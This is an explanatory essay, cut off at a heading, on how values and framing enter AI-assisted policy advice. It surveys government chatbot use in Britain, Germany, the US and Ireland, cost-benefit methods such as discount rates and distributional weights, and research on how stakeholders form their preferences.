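# AI policy advice: stakeholders' values or analysts' framings

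## What AI policy advisers do and where framing enters their advice

An AI policy adviser is a language model that someone uses to analyse a public decision, set out the options or recommend one. It may be a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or a tool a government has built for its own staff. The official is the minister, civil servant, legislator or aide who asks for the advice and answers for its use.

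An official might ask a chatbot for the best way to reduce urban traffic congestion. *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines by Helming and Marsh from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, gives two possible replies. One recommends charging drivers to use busy roads, on the grounds that this is the most efficient remedy, cutting peak-hour traffic by 15 to 25 per cent and raising money. The other recommends more public transport, on the grounds that it serves people at every income and builds something lasting. Helming and Marsh call both replies factually defensible. They differ because "best" means most efficient in the first and fairest in the second.

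Checking the facts won't settle that difference, because it is about values. A value is something a person holds to matter in a decision, such as fairness or safety. Evidence can show how far a charge cuts traffic, but how much that cut is worth, if it also makes a hospital cleaner's drive to work more expensive, depends on what one cares about. A recommendation, the adviser's statement of which option to choose, always needs both evidence and values.

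Everyone the decision affects is a stakeholder, including the cleaner, shopkeepers, delivery firms and people who live beside the ring road. They are stakeholders even if they belong to no organisation and nobody consults them. Standing is narrower, because people have standing in an analysis only if their gains and losses affect its result. Someone who turned down a job in the centre because no early bus runs has a stake in transport policy, but has no standing in an analysis based on counts of current traffic.

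### Two kinds of framing

"Framing" covers two things. Wording framing changes how a question is put without changing the facts or the options. For example, the same congestion charge can be described as removing 20 per cent of peak traffic or as leaving 80 per cent of it on the road, and a reader may respond more favourably to one description than the other.

Analytic framing consists of the six choices that set up an analysis. In the congestion case, each can sway the result.

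| Choice | A version that helps the road charge | A version that helps public transport |
|---|---|---|
| The problem | Drivers don't pay for the delay they cause others | Many people have no workable alternative to driving |
| The options | A charge whose revenue pays for buses is on the list | The list holds only a flat charge and a larger bus fleet |
| Who has standing | People who travel in the city now | Also people who stay at home for want of a bus |
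| The measures | Minutes of delay, cost to the public purse | Share of income spent on travel, jobs within reach without a car |
| The time span | Five years | The working life of a tram line |
| The rule for combining them | Add up all gains and losses | Reject any option that leaves poorer commuters worse off |

The last row is the easiest to overlook, so an example with invented figures may help. A charge saves 60,000 commuters £2 a week each and costs 10,000 low-income commuters £6 a week each. More buses are worth 50p a week to each of the 70,000. The charge ranks first on total net gain, with £60,000 a week against £35,000 for the buses. Under a rule that no low-income commuter may lose, the buses are chosen on the same figures.

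Officials rarely fix all six choices when they ask for advice. In Helming and Marsh's scenario, the minister wants to reduce peak-hour congestion in city centres within five years and to balance the interests of different stakeholders. That brief settles the time span and most of the problem, but the minister doesn't name the stakeholders or give a rule for combining their interests. If the civil servant passes the question straight to a chatbot, the chatbot's answer will fill those gaps.

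The same scenario shows how the two kinds of framing can be hard to separate when the adviser is a language model. The civil servant asks again, this time for an approach that limits costs for low-income commuters, and the recommendation changes from the charge to public transport. Here the civil servant has deliberately changed the analytic framing. But a model receives everything a user tells it as wording, so a phrase the user considers politeness or background may also change the analysis. In small tests by AlgorithmWatch, changing the addressee was sometimes enough to reverse which position the model presented as supported by the evidence.

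### Why neither side is free of values

Stakeholders bring values to a policy question, but experts' methods may not be neutral. A traders' association that asks the city for more parking has already decided what the problem is (customers can't reach the shops), which options to consider and whose losses count. Residents of the same street who ask for less traffic have answered those questions differently.

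Experts make the same decisions when they choose a method, but less visibly. A transport analyst who adds up the minutes a scheme would save has chosen to measure the scheme by time saved and to sum the savings. Both choices may be sensible, but they don't follow from the data.

Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, gives a British example of how the choice of measure can change the assessment of a policy. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice split the probation service and handed low- and medium-risk offenders to private companies, which it paid by results. The ministry had forecast £10.4 billion in economic benefit. Afterwards the share of offenders who reoffended fell slightly, but the number of offences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent. The reform did a little good if judged by the share of people who reoffend, but harm if judged by the number of crimes. Gilbert's main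 complaint is that reoffending figures take two years to arrive, too late for anyone to step in.

Gilbert also recalls, from time in government, policies that four men from the same school put together overnight in Downing Street over pizza and beer. An AI adviser therefore doesn't replace a neutral procedure. Stakeholders' requests and analysts' methods both carry values, so the choice between them is about whose framing an analysis uses and who picked it. With an AI adviser, the company that built the model may also have picked the framing.

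### Where a model's framing comes from

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by repeating that prediction. The prompt is what the user gives it, such as the question, pasted documents and remarks about who the briefing is for. Economists, bus campaigners and motoring columnists have all written about congestion, and a model that has had only this first training could continue in the manner of any of them.

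Post-training narrows the range. In this later stage, the developer shapes how the model behaves, typically by having people or other models rate its replies and adjusting it towards the kind that rate well. The model's default is what it does when a request doesn't specify values or framing. Nobody in a transport ministry chose that default, and quite possibly nobody at the developer did either, at least not with road charges in mind.

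### Governments as users, 2025 and 2026

Redbox, the British government's in-house assistant, is among the best documented of these tools. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published an official record of it in April 2025. Civil servants chose a model from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, uploaded documents and asked for them to be summarised, redrafted or grouped by theme. In February 2025 about 2,000 people in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and No 10 used it, and about 150 more joined each week. DSIT had found that detailed built-in instructions produced confusing answers, so it made Redbox "the thinnest possible wrapper" around the commercial models. Redbox therefore did little to alter whatever default framing those models had.

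Redbox had over 6,000 users by summer 2025, but by October the British government was winding it down, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*. Microsoft's Copilot had become free to many departments. The Cabinet Office turned to Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT Enterprise for 2,500 staff. The tax authority started with 32,000 Copilot licences and planned 50,000 for 2026, according to Think Digital Partners' *HMRC launches largest government Copilot rollout* (2025). In a letter described in Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid 'strategic changes' to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), a minister confirmed that Redbox and other pilots had closed and said that widely available platforms had overtaken several of them.

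Some specialised tools remain in use. The Department for Business and Trade turned its own version of Redbox into DBT Assist, and *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes a function that checks submissions to ministers. One policy adviser liked how it "challenges the clarity of argument and evidence bases". This goes beyond proofreading, because calling an evidence base weak requires a view of what evidence the question calls for. Another tool, Consult, analyses the public's responses to government consultations, so an official who reads the analysis is reading a model's account of what stakeholders said. Government Digital Service's *Innovation and prototyping* reports 38 live consultations in ten departments so far and sets out plans to offer Consult to all central departments from 2027.

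British ministers want civil servants to use AI more. In autumn 2026, new guidance told them to use it only when necessary, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had the guidance rewritten within days (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister updates guidance after 'don't thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*). The new text makes officials responsible for any content or decisions they produce with AI.

The most detailed account from Germany comes from Karsten Wildberger, the federal digital minister, who told Die Zeit that he often spends one to two hours a day with chatbots, Claude in particular, to structure his thoughts. According to AlgorithmWatch's account of the interview, he gives the chatbot loose ideas, asks it for a structure and two or three more ideas, reflects, and repeats the process, usually four or five times. This is much how a list of options gets drawn up, though it is some distance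 from asking the chatbot what to decide.

Yet when AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. *Nutzung von generativer Künstlicher Intelligenz durch die Bundesregierung* (Lemke, Vogtschmidt and colleagues, 2026), a parliamentary question from the opposition party Die Linke, took this up and noted that he had described the daily use as private. By then, Schach's *Das komfortable Gefühl einer in sich stimmigen Erzählung* (2026) had reported in Die Zeit that AI had apparently written large parts of several of his speeches and guest articles. Wildberger conceded that guest articles had appeared without a label, according to ntv's *Digitalminister Wildberger ließ Texte von KI schreiben* (2026). It is hard to separate private thinking from official work if he relies on chatbots for both.

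The US Department of Transportation planned to go further and draft regulations with Gemini. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained records and spoke to six staff members. At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should need no more than 20 minutes for a first version. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to giving rulemaking to a high school intern. One staff member recalled the presenter dismissing most of what goes into the preambles of regulations as "word salad". In the preamble, a US agency explains what problem it saw, which alternatives it weighed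 and why it chose as it did. An agency that leaves the preamble to a model therefore also leaves it the analytic framing, or at least the public account of it.

Members of the Irish parliament had asked over 41,000 parliamentary questions by early June 2026, up from 29,000 in the same period of 2025. *AI creating Dáil 'bottleneck' due to surge in parliamentary questions being asked* (Burne, 2026) connects the increase with AI. In August, departments said civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or the media, according to *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026). This limit applies to the text of an answer, so an official who asks a chatbot what the options are and then writes the reply by hand would seem to comply.

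### What officials type

Hardly anyone outside government can see the prompt behind a piece of AI policy advice, so it is hard to know whose framing went into it. For example, observers worked out the formula behind the American tariffs of April 2025 and found that several chatbots give the same formula when asked how to solve a trade deficit. A person could also have thought of such a simple formula. AlgorithmWatch thinks the administration probably took it from a chatbot but admits that nobody can prove it.

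The British government has released the ChatGPT prompts of one minister, Peter Kyle, from his time as technology secretary (notice for DSIT's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). The release contained seven questions, most of them simple. In one, Kyle asked why small and medium-sized businesses were so slow to adopt AI, which assumes that slow adoption is the problem. The government then refused broader requests as "vexatious".

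*Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the ICO, the British regulator, treats prompts that staff write for work as open to requests if the public body holds them. Public bodies often don't hold the prompts, however, or can't retrieve them. Departments said they kept no record of what staff had typed into Redbox, which surprised a data protection specialist in Mishcon de Reya's *UK Government use of AI* (2025). The tool stored entries for 30 days, and DSIT said that even administrators could not read them.

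The fullest evidence comes from city governments in Washington state. *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) draws on thousands of pages of ChatGPT logs that two public broadcasters obtained, mostly from the cities of Bellingham and Everett. The logs come from local staff and include none from elected officials. Bellingham's mayor said her chats were never saved because she had not been logged in. Most of the requests are for routine help with code, spreadsheets or the tone of an email.

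A few of these exchanges are policy advice in the full sense. A staff member asked ChatGPT to sort 29 public comments on Everett's development plan, and it reported significant concern about the pace of building. The staff member read the same comments, found them broadly in favour of more housing, and told ChatGPT so, and it offered to revise its analysis. Another staff member uploaded a draft ordinance on tenant protections and asked what policy questions the city should consider. The staff member didn't specify a goal or a group whose interests should come first, which left ChatGPT to choose the questions.

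## Cost-benefit analysis and the choices inside it

ChatGPT chose a new framing for every policy it worked on for city staff in Washington state. Governments have long tried to stop their analysts from doing the same, mainly by using cost-benefit analysis, which compares policies by the money value of all their gains and losses, discounted to the present. According to *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (Graham and Noe, 2026), the US Congress required in 1936 that the benefits of flood control projects, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceed their costs. Two analysts who follow the same manual with the same evidence should reach roughly the same answer. But whoever writes the manual has to decide how much a later gain is worth, whose gains count for more and what gets a price. The British and US governments have between them changed all three since 2023.

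### Turning gains and losses into money

The basic measure is willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get a gain or avoid a loss. If a driver would pay up to £4 to save half an hour, the half hour is worth £4 in the analysis, even if the driver gets it free.

Many gains have no market price, so analysts must estimate one. The British government's manual, HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, recommends looking first at what people do. Analysts can compare house prices near a park with prices elsewhere, or add up the time and fares people spend reaching a free beauty spot. They can also survey people about what they would pay. The Treasury allows this only where there is no robust evidence from behaviour, because survey answers are often biased or inconsistent. The health department nevertheless uses surveys to value a year of life in good health.

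Analysts apply the same reasoning to the risk of death. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay £20 for a measure that cuts their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay £2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The £2 million is the value of a statistical life, which is willingness to pay divided by the reduction in risk (£20 ÷ 0.00001). It is not the amount someone would accept in exchange for their life. Economists often estimate it from the extra wages people accept for dangerous jobs. Republican and Democratic administrations have used different values, as Newsday reports, so the same number of lives saved can justify a more expensive rule under one president than another.

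Adding up gains and losses requires a rule for how to treat the losers. The usual one is the Kaldor-Hicks test, named after the British economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, who published the idea in 1939. A policy passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. For example, if a road charge is worth £15 million a year to better-off residents and costs poorer ones £3 million, the winners could hand over £3 million and keep £12 million, so the charge passes, leaving aside the cost of setting it up. It passes even if the winners hand over nothing, and economists have criticised the test for this since the 1940s. Hicks's student I. M. D. Little was one of the first to do so.

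Gains and losses also arrive at different times. Discounting reduces later ones by a fixed percentage for each year of delay, called the discount rate. The sum of the results is the net present value:

NPV = −K + Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ, for t = 1 to T

Here K is the cost at the start, Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, r is the discount rate and T is the number of years. A benefit of £1,000 in five years' time is worth £842 today if the discount rate is 3.5 per cent, and £863 if it is 3 per cent. A policy with a positive net present value does more good than harm by this measure.

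An analyst can also apply distributional weights, which make a pound count for more when it goes to a poorer person, on the argument that an extra £1,000 matters more to a household with little money. The Treasury's formula divides the national median income by the group's median income, after adjusting for household size, and raises the result to the power 1.3. A group on half the national median therefore gets a weight of about 2.5. The exponent is an estimate of how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. An exponent of zero would give everyone a weight of 1.

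### A road charge against a bus plan

An invented case shows how much the discount rate and the weights can matter. A city can either introduce a road charge or expand its bus service. Each option costs £120 million upfront and runs for 30 years. The charge brings better-off residents £15 million a year, mostly in time saved, and costs poorer residents £3 million a year. The bus plan brings better-off residents £3 million a year and poorer residents £5 million.

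| Net present value | 3% discount rate | 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Charge +£115m, buses +£37m | Charge +£29m, buses −£21m |
| Weight of 2 on poorer residents | Charge +£56m, buses +£135m | Charge −£8m, buses +£41m |

With equal weights, the charge yields £12 million a year and the buses £8 million. At 3 per cent, £1 a year for 30 years is worth £19.60 today, so the charge is worth about £115 million (12 × 19.60 − 120). At 7 per cent, the same £1 a year is worth £12.41. Doubling the weight on poorer residents cuts the charge's yearly total to £9 million (15 − 2 × 3) and raises the buses' total to £13 million (3 + 2 × 5).

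The discount rate changes which options pass. At 3 per cent, both pass with either set of weights. At 7 per cent, the buses fail if everyone counts equally, and the charge fails if poorer residents count double. The rate does not change which option ranks first, because both cost the same at the start and each then yields a constant benefit every year. If one option were a tram line whose benefits built up slowly, a higher rate could change the ranking too.

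The weights change which option ranks first. The charge comes first in both cells of the top row, and the buses come first in both cells of the bottom row. All four cells use the same traffic forecast, so when an analyst tells an official that "the analysis" favours the charge, that result depends on the weights as well as the forecast.

Even the bottom row applies only mild weighting, because it leaves better-off residents with a weight of 1, which the Treasury's formula would reduce. If their income were one and a half times the national median, their weight would be about 0.6, and the charge would fail by more than £60 million even at 3 per cent. The example also counts the £120 million at face value, as if people on average incomes paid it. If poorer residents paid much of it through local taxes, both options would look worse.

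Graham and Noe suggest that agencies could avoid choosing a weight by publishing a separate analysis for people on low incomes next to the ordinary one. Here the separate analysis would show poorer residents losing £3 million a year from the charge and gaining £5 million from the buses, before their share of the starting cost. The official would still have to decide how much this mattered. Stakeholders could help to set a weight, or the analyst could report the weight at which the ranking reverses.

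### The British rules

British government departments must follow the Green Book for significant public spending and should use it for regulations. It settles several framing choices before anyone collects data. Only residents of the United Kingdom have standing, which leaves out visitors and people who might move there. Analysts count effects over 60 years for roads and railways but 10 years for regulations.

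Ministers set the objectives, and analysts must drop any option that doesn't meet them before the detailed comparison begins. If the objective is to cut peak-hour traffic by a fifth and the bus plan wouldn't achieve that, analysts must drop it before they assess its value to poorer residents.

The Treasury tells officials not to reject a proposal just because its ratio of benefits to costs falls below some threshold. It accepts that a proposal with a ratio below one may still be good value if it has large benefits that nobody can price. Officials must also consider risk, effects on the public finances and, where relevant, who gains or loses. Analysts who use distributional weights have to show the unweighted results as well.

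The discount rate changed in autumn 2026. The old rate of 3.5 per cent came from a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + μg + L

The first term, δ, is how much less people value something simply because it comes later. The second multiplies expected growth in consumption per person, g, by μ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If people will be richer in future, an extra pound will benefit them less than it would benefit people now. The third, L, allows for the risk of catastrophe. The Treasury used 0.5 + (1 × 2) + 1 = 3.5 per cent.

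The growth figure of 2 per cent was the average for 1949 to 1999. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent study for the Treasury, proposed 1.5 per cent instead. They also raised μ to 1.25, dropped L and deducted half a point for the possibility of severe economic shocks, because that possibility makes safe future income more valuable. These changes give a discount rate of 1.875 per cent. They settled on a rate of 2 per cent after looking at government bond yields, a survey and international guidelines, then added a point for the risk that a project's benefits rise and fall with the economy.

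The government adopted the resulting 3 per cent as its headline rate and confirmed it in the Budget, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works. The government accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years. HM Treasury revised *The Green Book*'s approach to discounting on 28 October, according to its page for the guidance. In the invented case, cutting the rate from 3.5 to 3 per cent would raise the bus plan's value from £27 million to £37 million.

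Better data could settle some of this, such as the growth rate, but not all of it. Some people set δ at zero because they think people's welfare shouldn't count for less just because they live later. Freeman and Groom keep it at 0.5 per cent, based on the best evidence and expert opinion they could find, though they admit that good estimates are scarce. They also propose 1.25 for both μ and the exponent in the distributional weights. The two are closely related, since μ is used to compare richer and poorer people at different times and the exponent is used to compare richer and poorer people now.

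An opposition MP soon asked in Parliament how the new rate affected the total cost, over 99 years, of the payments Britain had agreed to make to Mauritius under a treaty on the Chagos Islands. In UK Parliament's *Chagos Islands* (2026), the minister replied that the payments were still worth £101 million a year in today's money and that only the rate in the present value calculation had changed. On a simplified calculation, £101 million a year for 99 years is worth about £2.8 billion at a flat 3.5 per cent and £3.2 billion at a flat 3 per cent. The minister was right that taxpayers would pay the same amount, but the deal had become more expensive by the government's own method of valuing long commitments.

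### The American rules

In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, reviews important regulations before agencies issue them. The budget office's instructions for cost-benefit analysis are in Circular A-4. The Biden administration rewrote the 2003 version in November 2023, and the Trump administration restored it in 2025. Graham and Noe, who worked at OIRA under George W. Bush and helped establish some of the earlier practices, compare the two versions.

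| Choice | 2003 text, restored in 2025 | 2023 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | Report results at both 3% and 7% | 2%, with lower rates allowed for the distant future |
| Weights | Everyone's dollar counts equally | Agencies may give poorer households more weight, but must also show unweighted results |
| Who has standing | Mainly US citizens, with effects abroad as an optional addition | More emphasis on global effects, and no separate US figure where one is impractical |

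The revision applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024 and to other final rules from 1 January 2025, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). An executive order of 31 January 2025 revoked it.

EDGI, an environmental data group that opposed the reversal, argues in *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that a 2 per cent discount rate makes analyses much more favourable to policies that protect future generations. The arithmetic supports this. A $1 million benefit in 50 years is worth about $370,000 today at 2 per cent, $230,000 at 3 per cent and $34,000 at 7 per cent.

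Most of the outside experts who reviewed the draft revision of Circular A-4 for the budget office considered its main changes on discounting, distribution and scope ill-advised, according to one of the reviewers, Blomquist (2025), in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*. Another reviewer, Cordes (2026), supports an update, with some caveats, in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

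Most reviewers preferred several discount rates to one, because a single rate suggests more precision than economists can offer. Freeman and Groom instead recommend that Britain use one rate for each level of risk and length of project, without testing alternatives. This has the practical advantage that a department can't pick whichever rate suits its project. But at the 2 per cent rate of the 2023 revision, the buses in the invented case are worth £59 million with equal weights, and an official who saw only that figure wouldn't know that they fail at 7 per cent.

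Income weights attracted serious objections as well, and Graham and Noe think agencies would have found them very hard to apply. Yet they accept that no set of weights has a definitive scientific case, including the conventional one. Choosing a weight of 1 takes a value judgement just as choosing a weight of 2 does, but equal weights are easier to miss because analysts don't have to write them down.

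These choices can also matter in court. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. Opponents can therefore cite an agency's own figures against its rule, and an agency that leaves out a large benefit may make the rule easier to overturn.

### Whether to price cleaner air

On 12 January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released a final rule on pollution from fuel-burning turbines in power plants. In its analysis of the rule, the agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). Researchers have linked long-term exposure to these pollutants with asthma, heart and lung disease and early death. The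 EPA had priced these health benefits for years, and the new rule also weakened the limits on turbines, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026).

In 2024, the EPA's analysis for turbines put these benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year, according to *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*. The 2026 analysis has no figure for them, so they no longer add to the rule's net benefits. The final rule is weaker than the one the EPA proposed in 2024, which would explain a smaller figure but not the lack of one.

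With a larger rule, the same decision could turn a big net benefit into a net cost. Newsday reports that the Biden-era EPA estimated its rule on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every $1 spent, a net gain of up to $76. If the EPA had put no price on those health benefits, the dollar totals would show a loss of about $1 for every $1 spent, although the rule would prevent just as many deaths.

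The EPA cites uncertainty, arguing that its earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that emissions have fallen so much. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* quotes this argument and disputes it. According to ABC News (2026), EPA head Lee Zeldin wrote that the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits. A spokesperson made the same point in Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026): "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering". The EPA plans to resume pricing once updated models meet its standards.

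A range can express the uncertainty, as the 2024 estimate for turbines did. Forecasts of what a rule will cost companies are uncertain too. If an analysis gives the costs in dollars and the benefits in tonnes of pollution, the reader has to make the comparison that the analysis was meant to provide.

The Biden administration also set aside a price it found too uncertain. Its EPA calculated the climate benefits of new vehicle standards using the social cost of carbon, a dollar value for the damage done by each tonne of emissions. Graham and Noe point out that the agency then declined to use that figure to decide how strict the standards should be. It still included the figure in its analysis, so readers could see what it had set aside.

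The White House's *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* (OIRA, 2026) reports $211.8 billion in cost savings from deregulation in fiscal 2025 but gives no figure for any benefits that people lost as a result.

### The case for the method

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA under Barack Obama, is probably the best-known defender of cost-benefit analysis. In *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018), he argues that people judge risks by whichever examples come easily to mind, and that officials need a discipline that makes them consider all the consequences. After a train crash, for example, a minister may want to spend heavily on rail safety even if the same money would save more lives on the roads. Estimating the cost per life saved makes that difference harder to overlook.

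Such consistency could bring large gains. In 1996, Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated that the United States could save 60,000 more lives a year at no extra cost by moving money between its life-saving measures.

Cost-benefit analysis also counts people who never contact the government. A city's shopkeepers may have an association that meets the mayor. The 50,000 passengers who would each save four minutes on a faster bus probably don't, but the analysis adds up their minutes. Graham and Noe see a similar benefit inside government, where an agency devoted to one mission can develop tunnel vision. But this protection covers only people with standing, meaning those whose gains and losses are counted. An analysis based on current traffic leaves out someone who turned down a job because there was no early bus.

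Cost-benefit analysis can also expose bad rules. Robert Hahn reviewed major US regulations from 1990 to 1995 and found that half would fail a cost-benefit test. The method does not always favour business, and environmentalists have long wanted stricter cost-benefit tests for dams.

In practice, agencies often fall well short of what the method requires. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner examined 106 major US rules from 2010 to 2013 and found that agencies had fully quantified the costs and benefits of only two. Graham and Noe cite this as a reason to do more analysis, which they think AI could make cheaper and more robust. They admit that their time at OIRA may have biased them. The finding weakens any claim that cost-benefit analysis already gives officials a complete picture.

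### Objections and replies

Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. A consultant might pay £10 to save half an hour, while a hospital cleaner might pay 50p, though the cleaner may need the time more. If an analyst uses those figures directly, a road through the consultant's suburb will probably rank above a bus to the cleaner's estate. Frank Ackerman, an economist, and Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, argue in *Priceless* (2004) that cost-benefit analysis pays too little attention to who gains and who suffers.

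Defenders of cost-benefit analysis reply that analysts can use one average value for everyone's time or safety, which removes the most obvious unfairness, or they can apply distributional weights. Many economists would rather choose the most efficient policy and help poorer people through taxes and benefits. But a transport minister who introduces a road charge doesn't control income tax, and the compensation may never come.

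Sunstein adds that poorer people can lose from rules meant to help them if they have to pay for those rules themselves. If a water company must remove a tiny risk and adds £100 to every bill, a family that would rather have the £100 is worse off. The argument is good for water bills but much weaker for factory smoke, because the people who breathe it mostly don't pay to clean it up. Weights answer the objection more fully, but using them means admitting that the method needs a value judgement from outside.

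Ackerman and Heinzerling's deeper objection is that life, health and nature have no meaningful price. They also object to discounting future deaths. At 7 per cent, 100 deaths in 50 years' time count for about as much as three deaths today, and at 3 per cent for about as much as 23. The Green Book's February 2026 text uses a lower rate of 1.5 per cent for health, at which they would count for about as much as 48. Freeman and Groom would discount health at the same rate as everything else but increase its money value by about 2 per cent a year, which has almost the same effect as using the lower rate.

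The usual reply is that refusing to name a price doesn't avoid the trade-off. A city that spends £120 million on buses can't spend that money on a hospital, so its choice implies a value for health whether or not anyone writes it down. Analysts can also leave an effect unpriced and work out how much it would have to be worth for the policy's benefits to exceed its costs, as the Treasury suggests. An official can then judge whether saving a wetland is worth at least £4 million, say, which is easier than deciding exactly what it is worth.

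Another way around the problem is cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares the costs of different ways to achieve the same result. Analysts can use it to find the cheapest way to save a wetland, but not to decide whether to save it. Graham and Noe warn that regulators who use it alone will rely on intuition for that decision.

Ackerman and Heinzerling also worry that whatever has no price will be overlooked. The turbine rule gives this worry some support, but it also complicates their position, because the agency that refused to price health in 2026 was weakening pollution limits, and its critics wanted the price restored.

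The philosopher Mark Sagoff objects that willingness to pay measures the wrong thing. *The Economy of the Earth* (1988) describes students' reactions to a plan for a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many would have enjoyed skiing there and few wanted to hike in the wilderness, yet they opposed the resort. They wanted it as consumers but thought it wrong as citizens. An analysis of what they would spend on lift passes would record only their view as consumers.

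Economists can reply that surveys capture the second view as well, by asking what people would pay to keep a valley wild even if they never went there. Sagoff thinks this treats a judgement as a desire. Students who call the resort wrong are making a claim that others can dispute with reasons, and how much the students can afford doesn't affect whether they are right. Defenders of cost-benefit analysis can argue more modestly that laws and ministers should first rule out whatever is wrong and leave the analysis to compare the remaining options. That is reasonable, but somebody has to hear and weigh the citizens' reasons before the analysis starts, and cost-benefit analysis has no procedure for doing so.

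## Stakeholders' values: whose they are, how they are elicited and how they are combined

When officials consult stakeholders, "what stakeholders want" can mean their interests, their stated preferences, their values or their judgements about what is right for everyone. A planner who asked what the Mineral King students wanted could have counted them as customers for the ski resort or as its opponents, depending on which of these the planner meant.

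### Four kinds of claim

Interests are whatever would make a person's life go better, whether or not the person realises it. A stated preference is the option someone picks when asked. Values are what matters to the person in the decision. A judgement about what is right for everyone is a claim about what ought to happen, such as the students' view that the resort would be wrong.

Suppose a city plans to charge drivers £4 for each rush-hour trip into the centre. A resident objects because she believes every car owner will pay £12 a day. She drives into the centre at rush hour twice a month. Most days she takes a bus, which the charge would speed up by ten minutes. The table compares her with people who will live in the city in 2060.

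| | The resident | People living there in 2060 |
|---|---|---|
| Interests | She gains more from the faster bus than she pays | Clean air, good transport, little inherited debt |
| Stated preference | Against the charge | None |
| Values | People on tight budgets shouldn't pay more to get to work | Unknown |
| Judgement | A city shouldn't charge for roads that taxpayers have already paid for | None, though others can make one about what they are owed |

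Suppose a consultation respondent opposes a road charge partly because she is wrong about the price and partly because she objects to paying twice for the same road. At the real price, she would gain. The best course is to tell her that price and ask again. If nobody can, the AI adviser should tell the official both that she objects and that one of her reasons is wrong. Sorting responses into "for" and "against" would count her as an opponent partly because of her mistake. Counting her as a supporter because she would gain would be presumptuous, since her objection to paying twice doesn't depend on the price.

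A stakeholder's judgement needs different treatment from her preference. If 600 people send in the same argument about paying twice, the official learns that it is popular, but it is no more correct than when one person made it, and somebody still has to answer it.

A count of stated preferences leaves out the people of 2060. Others can speak for their interests with some confidence, since they will presumably want clean air, but can only guess how much longer a journey they would accept to get it.

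### Preferences that people form while answering

Even a well-informed resident may have no preference between a road charge and a bus plan until someone asks. The psychologist Paul Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* that people often construct their preferences on the spot when a choice is important, complex or unfamiliar, and how they are asked affects the preferences they construct.

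Slovic and his fellow psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each is worth 9 chips on average, and participants chose the two about equally often. They also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and about 88 per cent of the time they set a higher price for the second. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87 per cent priced the second higher.

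Slovic's explanation is that people asked to name a sum of money start from the amount they could win, here 79 chips, and don't adjust far enough for the poor odds. People asked only to choose pay more attention to the odds.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated the work to discredit it, but to their surprise the reversals persisted. Later experimenters eliminated the reversals in markets where participants made such decisions repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent, but residents don't get that kind of practice with road charges.

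The effect also appears outside gambling. Slovic and two colleagues described two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When people had to choose, 67 per cent picked the programme that saved more lives. Other participants saw the same description with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have picked that programme. People can justify a choice by pointing to what matters most, in this case lives, but to fill in the missing number they have to think about how much money a life is worth.

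In another experiment, 41 per cent of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher money value on the computer. This is a problem for the surveys economists use to price things that are not sold in a market. A city that asks residents how much extra tax they would pay for cleaner air may get a different ranking from one that asks them to choose between options.

This gives whoever asks the question some influence over the answer, though it doesn't make people's answers worthless. Lichtenstein, Slovic and Gregory think designers of such surveys should accept this influence and work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". Slovic also cites the philosopher MacLean, who used the same research to warn doctors that they help construct a patient's preference when they explain the options, and that they should do so consciously and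 without dominating the patient.

### Keeney's value-focused thinking

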